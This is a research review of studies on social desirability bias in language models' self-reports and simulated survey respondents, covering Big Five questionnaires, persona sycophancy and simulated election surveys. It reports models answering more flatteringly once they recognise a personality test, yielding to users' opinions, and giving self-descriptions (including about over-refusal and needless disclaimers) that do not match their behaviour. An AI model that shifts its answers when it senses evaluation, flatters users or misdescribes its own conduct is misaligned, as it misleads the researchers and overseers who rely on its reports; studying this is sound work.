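Many of these questionnaires measure the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The traits are meant to be neutral, but most people would rather be conscientious than careless, and calm than neurotic.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave language models a standard set of 100 statements about these traits to rate from 1 to 5. They varied the number of statements per prompt from 1 to 20 and started a new conversation for each batch so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The table shows GPT-4's average scores.

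| Trait | One statement per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Shift in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 (downwards) |

On every trait, GPT-4 described itself more favourably when it saw twenty statements at once. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the top eighth.

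A favourable score alone would prove little, because an assistant trained to be pleasant may be accurate when it rates itself as agreeable. Comparing batch sizes is more informative. If GPT-4 were simply reporting a fixed trait, it should rate a statement the same way whether the statement appears alone or with nineteen others. But batch size does affect how easily the model can recognise that it is taking a personality test.

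Given five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The models that recognised the survey less often also tended to shift their answers less. When the number of statements per prompt rose from one to ten, GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.06 SDs and Llama 3's by 0.98, but GPT-3.5's by only 0.48 and PaLM 2's by 0.36. Claude 3 fits the pattern less well, with shifts of 0.62 for the larger version and 0.29 for the smaller.

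The researchers also told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and then showed it a single statement. Its scores shifted about as much as they did with five statements at once. This is better evidence that recognizing the survey matters than results from a long batch, because with one statement there are no earlier ratings to influence the answer. In a long batch, the model could push later ratings towards the extremes to keep them consistent with the first few.

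### Yes-saying and memorised answers

A model that agreed with almost any statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence, would also score high on conscientiousness if most of the statements described conscientious people. To test for this, Salecha and colleagues reworded every statement with a negation, so that agreeing counted against the trait. GPT-4's scores still moved in the desirable direction, but by 0.54 SDs, compared with 1.15 SDs when every statement was worded positively.

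The two figures give a rough estimate of how much of the shift was yes-saying. If yes-saying increases the shift in the positive version and reduces it equally in the negated one, the part due to desirability is the midpoint, about 0.85 SDs, or nearly three quarters of the shift in the positive version. This assumes that negation changes nothing else, which is doubtful because people also respond somewhat differently to negated statements.

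The shift was about as large when the researchers paraphrased the statements, which rules out recall of specific answers as the explanation, even though the original statements have been public for decades. The order of the statements also made little difference. A model could still know in general what a personality test looks like and which answers make a good impression, and that knowledge probably produces the effect.

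It is less clear which of GPT-4's self-descriptions was accurate. The twenty-statement prompt is closer to a human survey, because a person filling in such a questionnaire sees all the statements and knows what they are for. The experiment had no human participants and did not measure GPT-4's behaviour. It shows that the self-description depends on the setting, but it does not show how agreeable GPT-4 is.

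### Newer models and assigned personalities

Salecha and colleagues' models are now old, and none of them played a persona. The closest test of newer models, which used a different method, is *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026). The researchers wrote 50 personas with known positions on the Big Five traits, described with qualifiers of varying strength such as "very" or "a bit". Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played each persona twice, once instructed to answer honestly and once to make a really good impression.

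When the personas rated statements one by one, the second instruction moved their scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, and every shift was statistically significant. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts as comparable in size to those of people who were also told to make a good impression. The experiment therefore shows that recent models can imitate flattering self-report on request. Salecha and colleagues' models described themselves flatteringly without being asked, and this design can't show whether newer models still do.

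The comparison of sizes is also rough. Okada and colleagues divided the average shift by how much the shift varied between personas. This measure, like Cohen's *d*, would make personas that all react alike seem to shift more than people even if the average shift were the same.

As a remedy, they paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked the persona which described it better. Since neither choice looked better than the other, there was little to gain from faking, and only 4 of the 45 combinations still shifted significantly. The paired questions recovered the personas' assigned traits somewhat less accurately than ratings did, though most models still did acceptably. A survey about social pressure could use the same format, for example by pairing "I stand by my opinions" with an equally desirable statement about something else.

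In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) collected published self-reported Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025 and combined them into a desirability score from 0 to 1, which rose by about 0.047 a year. Newer models scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. The desirability score counts extraversion as undesirable, whereas Salecha and colleagues count it as desirable. Extraversion barely changed over the period, so reversing its sign would lower the yearly rise only to 0.042.

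A more serious weakness is that the trend concerns only the level of the scores. Developers may have made their models more conscientious, so the newer self-descriptions may be no more exaggerated than the old ones. The scores also come from several research teams that used different questionnaires.

Post-training is a likely source of the favourable profile. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their answers varied less when the researchers repeated the questions.

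### Asking for commitment, promising privacy

In *Exploring Social Desirability Response Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play 1,778 personas based on the backgrounds of respondents to the 2022 Gallup World Poll in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Hong Kong. Each persona answered with and without an opening request to read carefully and answer to the best of its ability. Earlier research found that such requests can make people's answers more socially desirable, perhaps by reminding them that someone will look at the answers.

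The personas then judged 13 true-or-false statements, such as that they are always courteous, even to disagreeable people. The request raised the average number of desirable answers from 4.60 to 5.49. But when the personas were asked whether they had given to charity, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month, the request lowered the average number of good deeds they reported from 1.13 to 1.04.

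Lee and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest that promising to answer carefully makes people less willing to tell an outright lie, such as claiming a donation they never made, and that GPT-4 may have reproduced this effect. A more mundane explanation is that the persona didn't mention donations, so a model asked to be careful had more reason to answer no. The comparison included no human respondents, so the study can't show whether people would react in the same two ways.

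The personas' answers about good deeds also look unlike social desirability bias. The personas mostly denied giving to charity in all four societies, although many real respondents in the United States and the United Kingdom said they had given. Some of those respondents may have exaggerated, but GPT-4 gave nearly identical answers for each society, so it is very unlikely to have been correcting for exaggeration in particular countries.

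Another way to detect the bias is to vary who will see the answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) asked 20 models whether 16 flattering or unflattering statements were true of them. They told the models in one version of the prompt that the answer would be confidential, and in the other that it would be public and traceable to them. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant that the model gave the more desirable answer in public.

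The effect was weak. Social desirability ranked 23rd among the 30 biases in the study, and GPT-4o scored 0.09 on it, compared with 0.66 on the bandwagon effect, the tendency to adopt an opinion because others hold it. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but GPT-4o, at least, seems to have been far more sensitive to other people's opinions than to being identified.

However, a low score is ambiguous, because a model scores zero whether it reports its faults both in private and in public or reports none in either. If post-training has already made the private answers flattering, the public ones can't be much more so. A promise of confidentiality may also have no effect on how models describe themselves, even if an audience affects what they choose. In the experiments by Bito and colleagues and by Bellina and colleagues, a sentence about who would see the reply made most models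 conform more.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Even flattering self-descriptions would be useful if they showed which models or personas were likely to give way to social pressure. To test whether they do, Han and colleagues adapted a task from Asch. A model first answered a moral dilemma with no correct solution, then saw the dilemma again, preceded by a user's opposing opinion. The researchers counted a change of answer as sycophancy. Other tasks measured risk-taking, stereotyping and honesty about confidence.

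Twelve post-trained models also filled in questionnaires about the Big Five and self-control. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people, where chance would give 50%.

The researchers then instructed the models to play an agreeable persona, using three different wordings, and tested how well sycophancy and self-reported agreeableness each predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. The persona changed the models' self-reports much more clearly than their sycophancy. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model was playing the persona were about 50 times as high. For sycophancy, the odds were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the three wordings did produce a significant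 link with sycophancy, but the odds were still only about 1.4 times as high.

This seems to contradict Bose's result, in which an agreeable persona made Llama 3.3 70B, one of the same twelve models, conform far more in the named Asch test. The wording of the personas may explain the difference. Bose's persona was close to an instruction to go along with the group, whereas Han and colleagues built theirs from words that describe agreeable people in general.

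The personas in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of agreeableness and sycophancy in role-play, are more like Bose's. Its 275 characters range from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and each description covers how the character communicates. Its agreeableness questionnaire also includes ten statements about avoiding conflict. Any difference in how readily such characters yield may arise because their descriptions told the model to yield, in which case agreeableness as a trait would explain little.

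Agreeableness didn't predict people's conformity in Franzen and Mader's experiment either, so a weak link between a model's agreeableness score and its sycophancy may be quite lifelike. The model is less lifelike in that a few words in a prompt can change its score a lot without changing its behaviour.

### Questions written for language models

One objection to these findings is that the Big Five describe how people differ, and language models may differ in other ways. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between assistants, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each question 30 times. Their answers fell into five consistent groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference,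 guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between how a model described itself and how people rated it was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with those of three models acting as judges, none of which rated models from its own developer, so the ratings weren't just noise.

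The mismatch between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness, or excessive caution, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick called itself a little less guarded than average, but people rated it among the more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-descriptions and people's ratings, though with only 25 models this could be chance.

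Contreras asked models about the same habits both as direct statements to rate and as short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). Asking personas "Would you change your mind?" might therefore give a quite different impression of which ones are easily swayed than asking "Your friends object at dinner. What do you do?"

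Personas' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings of their replies, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same replies. A researcher who checked the self-descriptions only against model judges would have concluded that they were fairly accurate. Many simulation studies rely on such judges, though Contreras treats the difference as only suggestive because the number of models was small.

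Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) found a similar gap in the advice models give. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, they turned questionnaire statements into more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas. Models often agreed that people should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. Both the questions and the dilemmas concerned what the model would recommend to others, so the gap doesn't come from comparing the model's own habits with its advice.

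Both of these studies compare models that speak as themselves. Differences between personas played by one model could be easier to detect, but the evidence from personas is not encouraging. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) had models play pupils with different degrees of ADHD. The simulated pupils mostly gave stable descriptions of themselves in questionnaires, but they did not consistently show the traits they had reported in conversation, which is all a trainee teacher practising on them would see.

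### Specific intentions in the same conversation

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the earlier tests made failure likely. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a particular behaviour at more than 0.20. Intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47 on average if the question names the same action and situation. For example, "I intend to flip cards carefully in this game" predicts what someone does in the game better than "I am a cautious person". Earlier studies had also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model couldn't see its questionnaire answers during the task.

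The researchers tested 11 models with both kinds of question on four tasks, including an Asch-style test of sycophancy. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompt wordings, and checked whether it behaved more sycophantically in runs where it had stated a stronger intention to go along. In a further test, they used 30 character descriptions in place of the varied settings. The table shows the average correlations.

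| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | little change |
| Unconscious stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

When the questions about intentions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted sycophancy as well as they usually predict behaviour in people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on any task, however the researchers arranged the conversations. So how well self-reports predict behaviour depends heavily on the type of question, and Han and colleagues' negative results partly reflect their choice of questionnaire.

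But the link for sycophancy disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues traced this to inconsistent behaviour. The models' stated intentions were fairly consistent across the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−0.02). In some models it was almost perfectly reversed. The settings that made Qwen 235B most sycophantic in one arrangement made it least sycophantic in the other (−0.96).

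The most plausible explanation is that the questionnaire influenced the models' behavior. They tended to adopt a way of behaving after being asked to evaluate it, even without instructions to be consistent. If so, the correlation of 0.47 reflects the effect of a model's earlier answers on its later behavior, not an ability to predict that behavior. Shirani and Bayati's voting simulation had the same problem in a more direct form, because it reminded simulated users of their stated intentions.

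For honesty about confidence, however, most of the link between self-description and behaviour remained when the two were measured in separate conversations, perhaps because training fixes how a model handles confidence more firmly than whether it agrees with someone. On stereotyping, the models that expressed the strongest intention to avoid bias in a given run made more stereotyped associations. This also held in separate conversations, so a self-description can consistently predict behaviour opposite to what it describes.

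Character descriptions made the models' self-reports more consistent in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but they did not restore the link between self-reports and sycophancy. The correlation rose only to 0.09, which is not reliably different from zero. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear link between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations, and the descriptions weakened it in both.

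Individual models differ widely from these averages. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stated intentions were negatively related to sycophantic behaviour even in the same conversation (−0.40). A researcher who wants to rely on personas' stated intentions would therefore need to test them for the particular model and behaviour.

### When a persona says it would yield

The nurse persona's "yes, probably" is therefore weak evidence of what the same persona would do if the researcher simulated the friends in a new conversation. Such answers could still be accurate on average. Suppose that 60 of 100 nurse personas say they would change their minds, and that 60 of the 100 later do. If what they say is uncorrelated with what they do, 36 of the 60 who said yes would change their minds, along with 24 of the 40 who said no. The answers would predict the overall rate exactly but would not help identify which nurses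 are easy to persuade.

The studies by Han and colleagues and by Kocielnik and colleagues measure only such links. They don't compare how often models say they would yield with how often they do, so they can't show whether personas overstate or understate their responsiveness.

Social desirability could push a persona's answer either way. A model may have learned from human text to deny being swayed, but the shift Salecha and colleagues found also makes models describe themselves as more agreeable and open. The flattering answer is yes if a question makes yielding sound like listening to others, and no if it makes yielding sound like weakness. A researcher could ask the nurse whether she would "reconsider after hearing her friends out" and whether she would "drop her view because her friends disliked it". Personas that readily agree to the first and reject the second may be responding to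 how the question makes them look.

The persona's answer is probably a better guide to what nurses would tell a survey than to what they would do. *SimBench* (2025), which compares models with people on 20 datasets, finds that models reproduce stated opinions and self-assessments better than choices, such as picking between gambles or resolving moral dilemmas. Because models do better on self-reports, the mismatch in the nurse example is more worrying for anyone who wants to predict survey answers. Most real nurses said no, so the personas got the survey answer wrong, whatever the nurses would do.

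A researcher who wants to know how the persona behaves has to simulate the friends' objections, preferably in a fresh conversation. If the persona has just said that it would probably change its mind, that statement is still in the prompt, and the model may give way because of it rather than because of the friends' objections.

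## Sensitive questions in a simulated election survey

Social pressure can affect an answer even when nobody applies it directly. A respondent who thinks growing racial diversity makes the country worse may tell a pollster something milder. A simulated respondent might also give the milder answer, because the model learned from people who did so or because its developers trained it to avoid offence. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested how far simulated American voters shift towards socially approved answers and whether a different prompt could correct this.

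The first version of the paper measured only how much simulated and human answers differed. The current, considerably extended version also measures whether the difference favours socially approved answers, and its conclusions are more cautious.

### Drawing the respondents

The human answers come from 5,441 people in the 2020 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters. Chapala and colleagues created the same number of personas, each with eight attributes: race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics and whether the person discusses politics. They drew each attribute separately, in proportion to how common it was among the real respondents. The sample therefore has the right shares of Democrats and conservatives, but far too many personas who are both strong Democrats and extremely conservative.

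Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini played the personas. They answered ten multiple-choice questions on subjects such as racial diversity, gender roles, gay marriage, refugees and gun regulation. Each answer was a single number, given in a fresh session.

The personas had no option to decline, so the researchers dropped human answers such as "don't know". On eight of the ten questions, about 13% of people gave no usable answer. Most of these missing answers probably come from people who skipped a whole part of the survey, because the rate was almost the same on all eight questions and only 1.3% on gay marriage. If many of these people were instead hiding opinions that others disapprove of, the human figures would be misleading.

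### Distance and direction

Both versions of the paper use Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of answers are. If *P* is the human distribution of answers, *Q* the simulated one and *M* the average of the two, then

distance = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

summed over the answer options. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

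The measure captures how far simulated answers are from real ones, but not in which direction. Suppose 40% of people favour a policy, 20% are neutral and 40% oppose it. A simulation with 60% in favour and 20% opposed has a distance of 0.039, and so does one with 20% in favour and 60% opposed. If favouring the policy is the socially approved answer, only the first simulation could be showing social desirability bias, but the first version of the paper reported no number that would distinguish the two.

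For the current version, five people labelled the most approved answer to each question, and all of them fixed their labels before seeing any model output. They initially agreed on seven of the ten questions and, after discussion, on nine. They found no approved answer to the question about the economy. The researchers then calculated

approval gap = approved answers from personas − approved answers from people,

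which this section gives in percentage points. (For questions with an ordered scale, answers near the approved end count partly.) They count a prompt as a remedy for social desirability bias on a question only if personas originally gave too many approved answers and the prompt reduces both the gap and the distance.

With the survey's original wording, all three models gave the approved answer more often, on average, than people did. There were exceptions, such as gun regulation, where Llama 3.1 8B gave the approved answer 33 points less often than people did.

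### Asking what "this respondent" would think

The most successful remedy was to ask about the persona in the third person. For example, the researchers reworded the health insurance question to ask how "this respondent" would assess government spending on health insurance. They also made other edits to four of the ten questions, such as replacing evaluative words. The table gives averages over the nine questions with an approved answer, and it shows the size of the approval gap but not its direction.

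| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people, original wording | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Change with new wording | −0.026 | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| Approval gap, original wording | 31 points | 18 points | 20 points |
| Change with new wording | −6.5 | +4.3 | −5.0 |

The new wording narrowed the approval gap for two of the models, but by about a quarter at most. Llama 3.1 70B's answers became slightly less like people's. It had originally given too many answers at both extremes and too few in the middle, and the new wording moved some of them from one extreme to the other.

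On income inequality, GPT-4.1-mini's personas gave fewer approved answers with the new wording, but their answers overall moved further from people's. On health insurance, both measures got worse. By the stricter test, the new wording worked for GPT-4.1-mini on five of the eight questions where it had given too many approved answers.

In the first version of the paper, Chapala and colleagues called rewording the most effective and consistent strategy. They still rank it first in the current version, but they now ask whether the average improvement would hold for other questions, and with only nine questions they mostly can't tell. The best evidence is for the third-person wording without the other edits. It reliably reduced both measures for Llama 3.1 8B, and it reduced the approval gap for GPT-4.1-mini by 4.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 8.2).

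When the comparison was repeated using GPT-4.1-mini and ten questions from the World Values Survey, only two questions passed the stricter test in all three simulated countries (the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain). One was about having a strong leader, and its approval gap in the Netherlands fell from 34 points to 29.

It isn't clear why the third person helps. The prompt may look less like a test of the model's own views. The model may be less likely to agree with whoever wrote the question. Or it may stop playing a character and start predicting what such a person would say. Only the second explanation involves sycophancy, and the experiment can't distinguish between the three.

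### Reversed questions and requests for sincerity

The other remedies mostly made GPT-4.1-mini worse.

| Prompt | Change in distance | Change in approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed wording (six questions) | +0.146 | +11.4 points |
| Instruction to value logic and evidence | +0.042 | +4.2 points |
| Request for sincerity, with a promise not to judge | +0.043 | +6.5 points |

The result for reversed wording depends heavily on one question. The original asked about a man working and a woman looking after the home, and the reversed version asked about a couple sharing both. Those aren't opposites, since someone can think that sharing is better without thinking that the traditional arrangement is worse. Nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's personas gave the approved answer to the reversed question, which widened the gap by 90 points. On the other five questions, the gap narrowed by an average of about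 4 points, close to the reduction with third-person wording.

The request for sincerity is more informative about social pressure. It included a statement that there were "no correct or desirable answers" and a promise that nobody would judge the persona's responses. GPT-4.1-mini's approval gap on refugees grew by 14 points with this request, although the promise should have reduced approved answers if fear of judgement caused them. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning judgement may remind the model of it, but they didn't test this. In the Gallup experiment, GPT-4's personas also reacted inconsistently to a request to answer carefully.

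Llama 3.1 8B reacted differently. On racial diversity, the promise and the instruction to value logic and evidence each removed almost all of its 35-point gap. Since such different instructions had nearly the same effect, they probably worked for the same reason, which may just be that any extra text disturbed the model's usual answer.

### A benchmark made of survey answers

The human answers in this study are also self-reports. Suppose 45% of people really favour admitting more refugees, but 55% say so in the survey, as do 65% of personas. The measured approval gap is 10 points, but the personas are 20 points above people's real opinions. A prompt that lowered the personas to 55% would close the measured gap by reproducing the human misreporting. A prompt that lowered them to 45% would match people's real opinions but still leave a measured gap of 10 points, as large as the original one.

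If people hide disapproved opinions, the simulated answers are even further from the truth than they look. Unlike in the nurse example, human misreporting can explain the difference between simulated and human answers only if people exaggerate their disapproved opinions, which is possible in some circles but unlikely to be common in a national survey.

The third-person wording makes the comparison harder to interpret. Survey researchers use such wording because people sometimes attribute to others an opinion they won't admit to holding. People might therefore also give fewer socially approved answers to the reworded questions, and those answers would be the proper benchmark for the reworded prompts. Chapala and colleagues instead compared the simulated answers to the reworded prompts with people's answers to the original questions, and they acknowledge that they never asked people the reworded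 questions.

Answers about refugees are also harder to check than answers about voting, because no public register records people's opinions. Randomised response could at least estimate how many people hide an opinion.

### When everyone gives the most common answer

GPT-4.1-mini's answers about racial diversity look like a clear case of social desirability bias. Roughly 56% of people said that growing diversity makes the country better, compared with almost all of the model's personas.

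But a model with no preference for approved answers would also show an approval gap if it gave every persona the most common answer. It would raise the share giving the approved answer from 56% to 100%, a gap of 44 points. GPT-4.1-mini's measured gap was 43 points. A loss of variety can therefore look like social desirability bias when the approved answer is also the most common one.

To tell the two apart, we need a question on which few people give the approved answer, and the survey has one about gender roles. Only about 5% of people gave the approved answer, which was apparently that the traditional arrangement is worse, while most said that it makes no difference. We estimated the shares below from the published gaps and the human answers by party.

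| Share giving the approved answer | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug addiction | 70% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Racial diversity | 56% | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| Gender roles | 5% | 29% | 10% | 0% |

GPT-4.1-mini answered these three questions almost exactly as a model that always gives the most common answer would. Llama 3.1 8B didn't follow this pattern, and it gave the approved answer on gender roles nearly six times as often as people did, which a loss of variety can't explain.

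A single question is weak evidence, and the interpretation depends on which answer is labeled socially desirable. The first version of the paper called "makes no difference" the safe answer on gender roles and "worse" a less acceptable one. By that standard, GPT-4.1-mini's personas were still choosing the answer least likely to offend.

The racial diversity answers may also reflect more than lost variety. Only 38% of real conservatives said that diversity makes the country better, but nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's conservative personas must have said so. The model could have been giving each group's most common answer if 38% was the largest share among the three options, but otherwise it was overriding the persona.

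Random sampling has little effect on the approval gap. The researchers normally sampled the models' answers at random, according to their probabilities. When they made GPT-4.1-mini always give its most likely answer instead, its average approval gap rose only from 19.8 to 20.8 points, evidently because one answer already had nearly all the probability on most questions.

Simulations with much more detailed personas also produce less varied answers than people give. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both people and twins. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

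Reduced variety in personas' answers doesn't change every kind of result. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee (2024) had ChatGPT personas rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The ratings varied less than those of real survey respondents, but the averages were close. For example, if people's ratings run from 20 to 80 and the personas' from 45 to 55, both can average 50. In a multiple-choice question, the same narrowing pushes personas into the most common option and changes the percentages. A researcher using the same model could therefore find an apparent social desirability bias with one answer format and none with another.

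### Politics and stereotypes

Another possibility is that the models lean left. On all nine questions, liberals gave the approved answer more often than conservatives, by 44 to 60 points on seven of them. Chapala and colleagues accept that they can't separate social desirability from political lean on those seven.

Political lean doesn't seem to fully explain GPT-4.1-mini's results. The approval gap was only 5 points on gun regulation, which divides liberals and conservatives by 58 points, but 30 points on drug addiction, which divides them by 18. A model that leaned left but was otherwise accurate should have shown a larger gap on gun regulation than on drug addiction. The drug addiction result is easier to explain by a loss of variety in the simulated answers, since 70% of people already gave the approved answer.

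Drawing each attribute separately could also have produced some of the gap. When a persona is both a Democrat and a conservative, the model's answer depends on which attribute it weights more. If it usually follows party in such cases and ideology in others, the total may shift without any preference for approved answers. The researchers think their conclusions hold because they compare only overall results. That is reasonable for comparisons between prompts, which all use personas drawn in the same way, but less so for the original gap between personas and people.

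*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), which reports Pew Research Center's test of synthetic surveys, found a different distortion. The simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In a separate overview, Pew says that studies of AI estimates, including its own, have found that these estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

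If all personas drifted towards the approved answer, differences between groups would shrink rather than grow. On refugees, 74% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans in the election study gave the approved answer. If the model instead gave everyone their party's stereotypical answer, those shares might become 100% and 0%. The difference between the parties would then be far too large, but the overall share would be about 50%, close to the true figure, so a researcher who looked only at the total would see little error.

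GPT-4.1-mini may be prone to such stereotyping because it made little use of anything except politics. The average distance between its answers and people's was 0.265 with no description of the respondent and 0.090 with the full description. Only ideology and party helped it much in reproducing real differences between groups. Telling it a persona's race had no detectable benefit of this kind, even though real racial groups answered differently.

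### The model's own default views

A model given a persona can also keep answering much as it would without one. Peng and colleagues compared each twin with a version of the model that had no information about the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those default answers but 0.252 away from the answers of the people they represented. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because people's answers vary more and are harder to predict. But the detailed twins were about as accurate as personas with demographics alone (74.8% and 74.6%). The extra detail did help rank people, raising the average correlation with their real answers from 0.15 to 0.20, which is still weak.

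The correlation was significantly lower on outcomes where social desirability was prominent, and the twins seemed to give more socially approved answers on these. They were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and to express willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare.

Other differences are harder to attribute to social desirability. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted online advertising less intrusive, but few people would expect to be admired for either opinion. A general tendency to express trust, in people as well as technology, would produce both kinds of answer.

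The World Values Survey results show a similar pattern on government surveillance, where GPT-4.1-mini's personas were less likely than people to take the approved position in all three countries, by 18 to 31 points. Neither a bias toward approved answers nor a bias toward the most common answer explains this, because both would push the personas toward the approved end of the scale, and most people were already near that end.

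Post-training is a plausible source of such defaults. The first version of the election study attributed most of the approval gap to developers' efforts to suppress harmful stereotypes, but the current version says only that post-training may be responsible. All three of its models had been post-trained, so the study could not compare them with models that had not. Post-training also leads models to describe themselves more favourably on personality questionnaires, but this doesn't show that it makes them less accurate about voters. A direct test would put the same election questions to the same model before and after post-training. It would need to measure how varied the answers are as well as how socially approved they are, because a model that only gave the majority's answer more consistently would also seem to favour approved answers more.

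## Separating overstated conformity from human misreporting

When personas give way to pressure more than people say they do, both the personas and the people can be responsible. Let *S* be the effect of the pressure on personas, *H* its true effect on people, and *u* the amount by which people under-report it. People then report an effect of *H* − *u*, and the observed gap is

*S* − (*H* − *u*) = (*S* − *H*) + *u*.

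The first part, *S* − *H*, is the personas' overstatement, and *u* is human misreporting. Comparing personas with a survey yields only the sum.

Suppose households receive a message that most of their neighbours have bought a doorbell camera. In this invented example, sales records show that the message raises purchases by 10 percentage points, but only 5% of the households that read it say they bought a camera because of it. Among personas, the message raises purchases by 12 points. The gap between the personas' response and the households' self-reports is 7 points, of which 5 are human misreporting and 2 are overstatement by the personas.

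People may be more willing to exaggerate their response when others approve of the behaviour. Suppose a second message says that most neighbours recycle their food waste. Collection records show a rise of 10 points, but a survey shows a rise of 15. Here *u* is negative because households that read the message are more likely to claim falsely that they recycle.

| Percentage points | Doorbell cameras | Food waste |
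|---|---|---|
| True effect on people (*H*) | 10 | 10 |
| Effect according to people's reports (*H* − *u*) | 5 | 15 |
| Effect on personas (*S*) | 12 | 12 |
| Observed gap | 7 | −3 |
| Overstatement by personas (*S* − *H*) | 2 | 2 |
| Human misreporting (*u*) | 5 | −5 |

The personas make the same error in both cases, but a researcher with only the survey would call them too responsive to the first message and not responsive enough to the second. If the personas had shown a 15-point rise in recycling, the gap would have been zero and the overstatement 5 points.

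Over-reporting a behaviour can make *u* positive or negative. As in the voting example, if the same share of non-recyclers lies with and without the message, the reported effect shrinks and *u* is positive. It turns negative only if the message makes lying sufficiently more common. Researchers therefore have to measure the sign of *u* as well as its size.

Errors in the records can shift points from one part to the other. If the shop fails to match 20% of camera purchases to the right household, a true effect of 10 points is measured as 8. The personas' overstatement then appears to be 4 points instead of 2, and human misreporting appears to be 3 instead of 5.

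### Predicting answers or behaviour

How accurate the personas in the camera example are depends on what they are used to predict. They miss the reported 5 points, the benchmark for a pollster forecasting survey answers, by 7 points, but they miss the recorded 10 points, the benchmark for a shop forecasting sales, by only 2. A persona that reproduced people's misreporting perfectly would suit the pollster but mislead the shop, so a study has to say in advance whether it aims to predict survey answers or actual behavior.

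The simulation should match that aim. A researcher who wants to predict sales puts the persona in the situation and records whether it buys, while one who wants to predict survey answers simulates the survey, including who is asking. For predicting sales, a persona's general description of itself is a poor substitute for observing its choice, since Contreras and Taubenfeld et al. both found that models' self-descriptions are weak evidence of how they behave.

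The quantities also need the same units. Nolan and colleagues' experiment doesn't yield a value for *u* because a motivation rating can't be subtracted from a change in kilowatt-hours. The researchers could have obtained a value by asking residents in every group how often they had used fans instead of air conditioning and recording how often they actually did.

### A combined experiment

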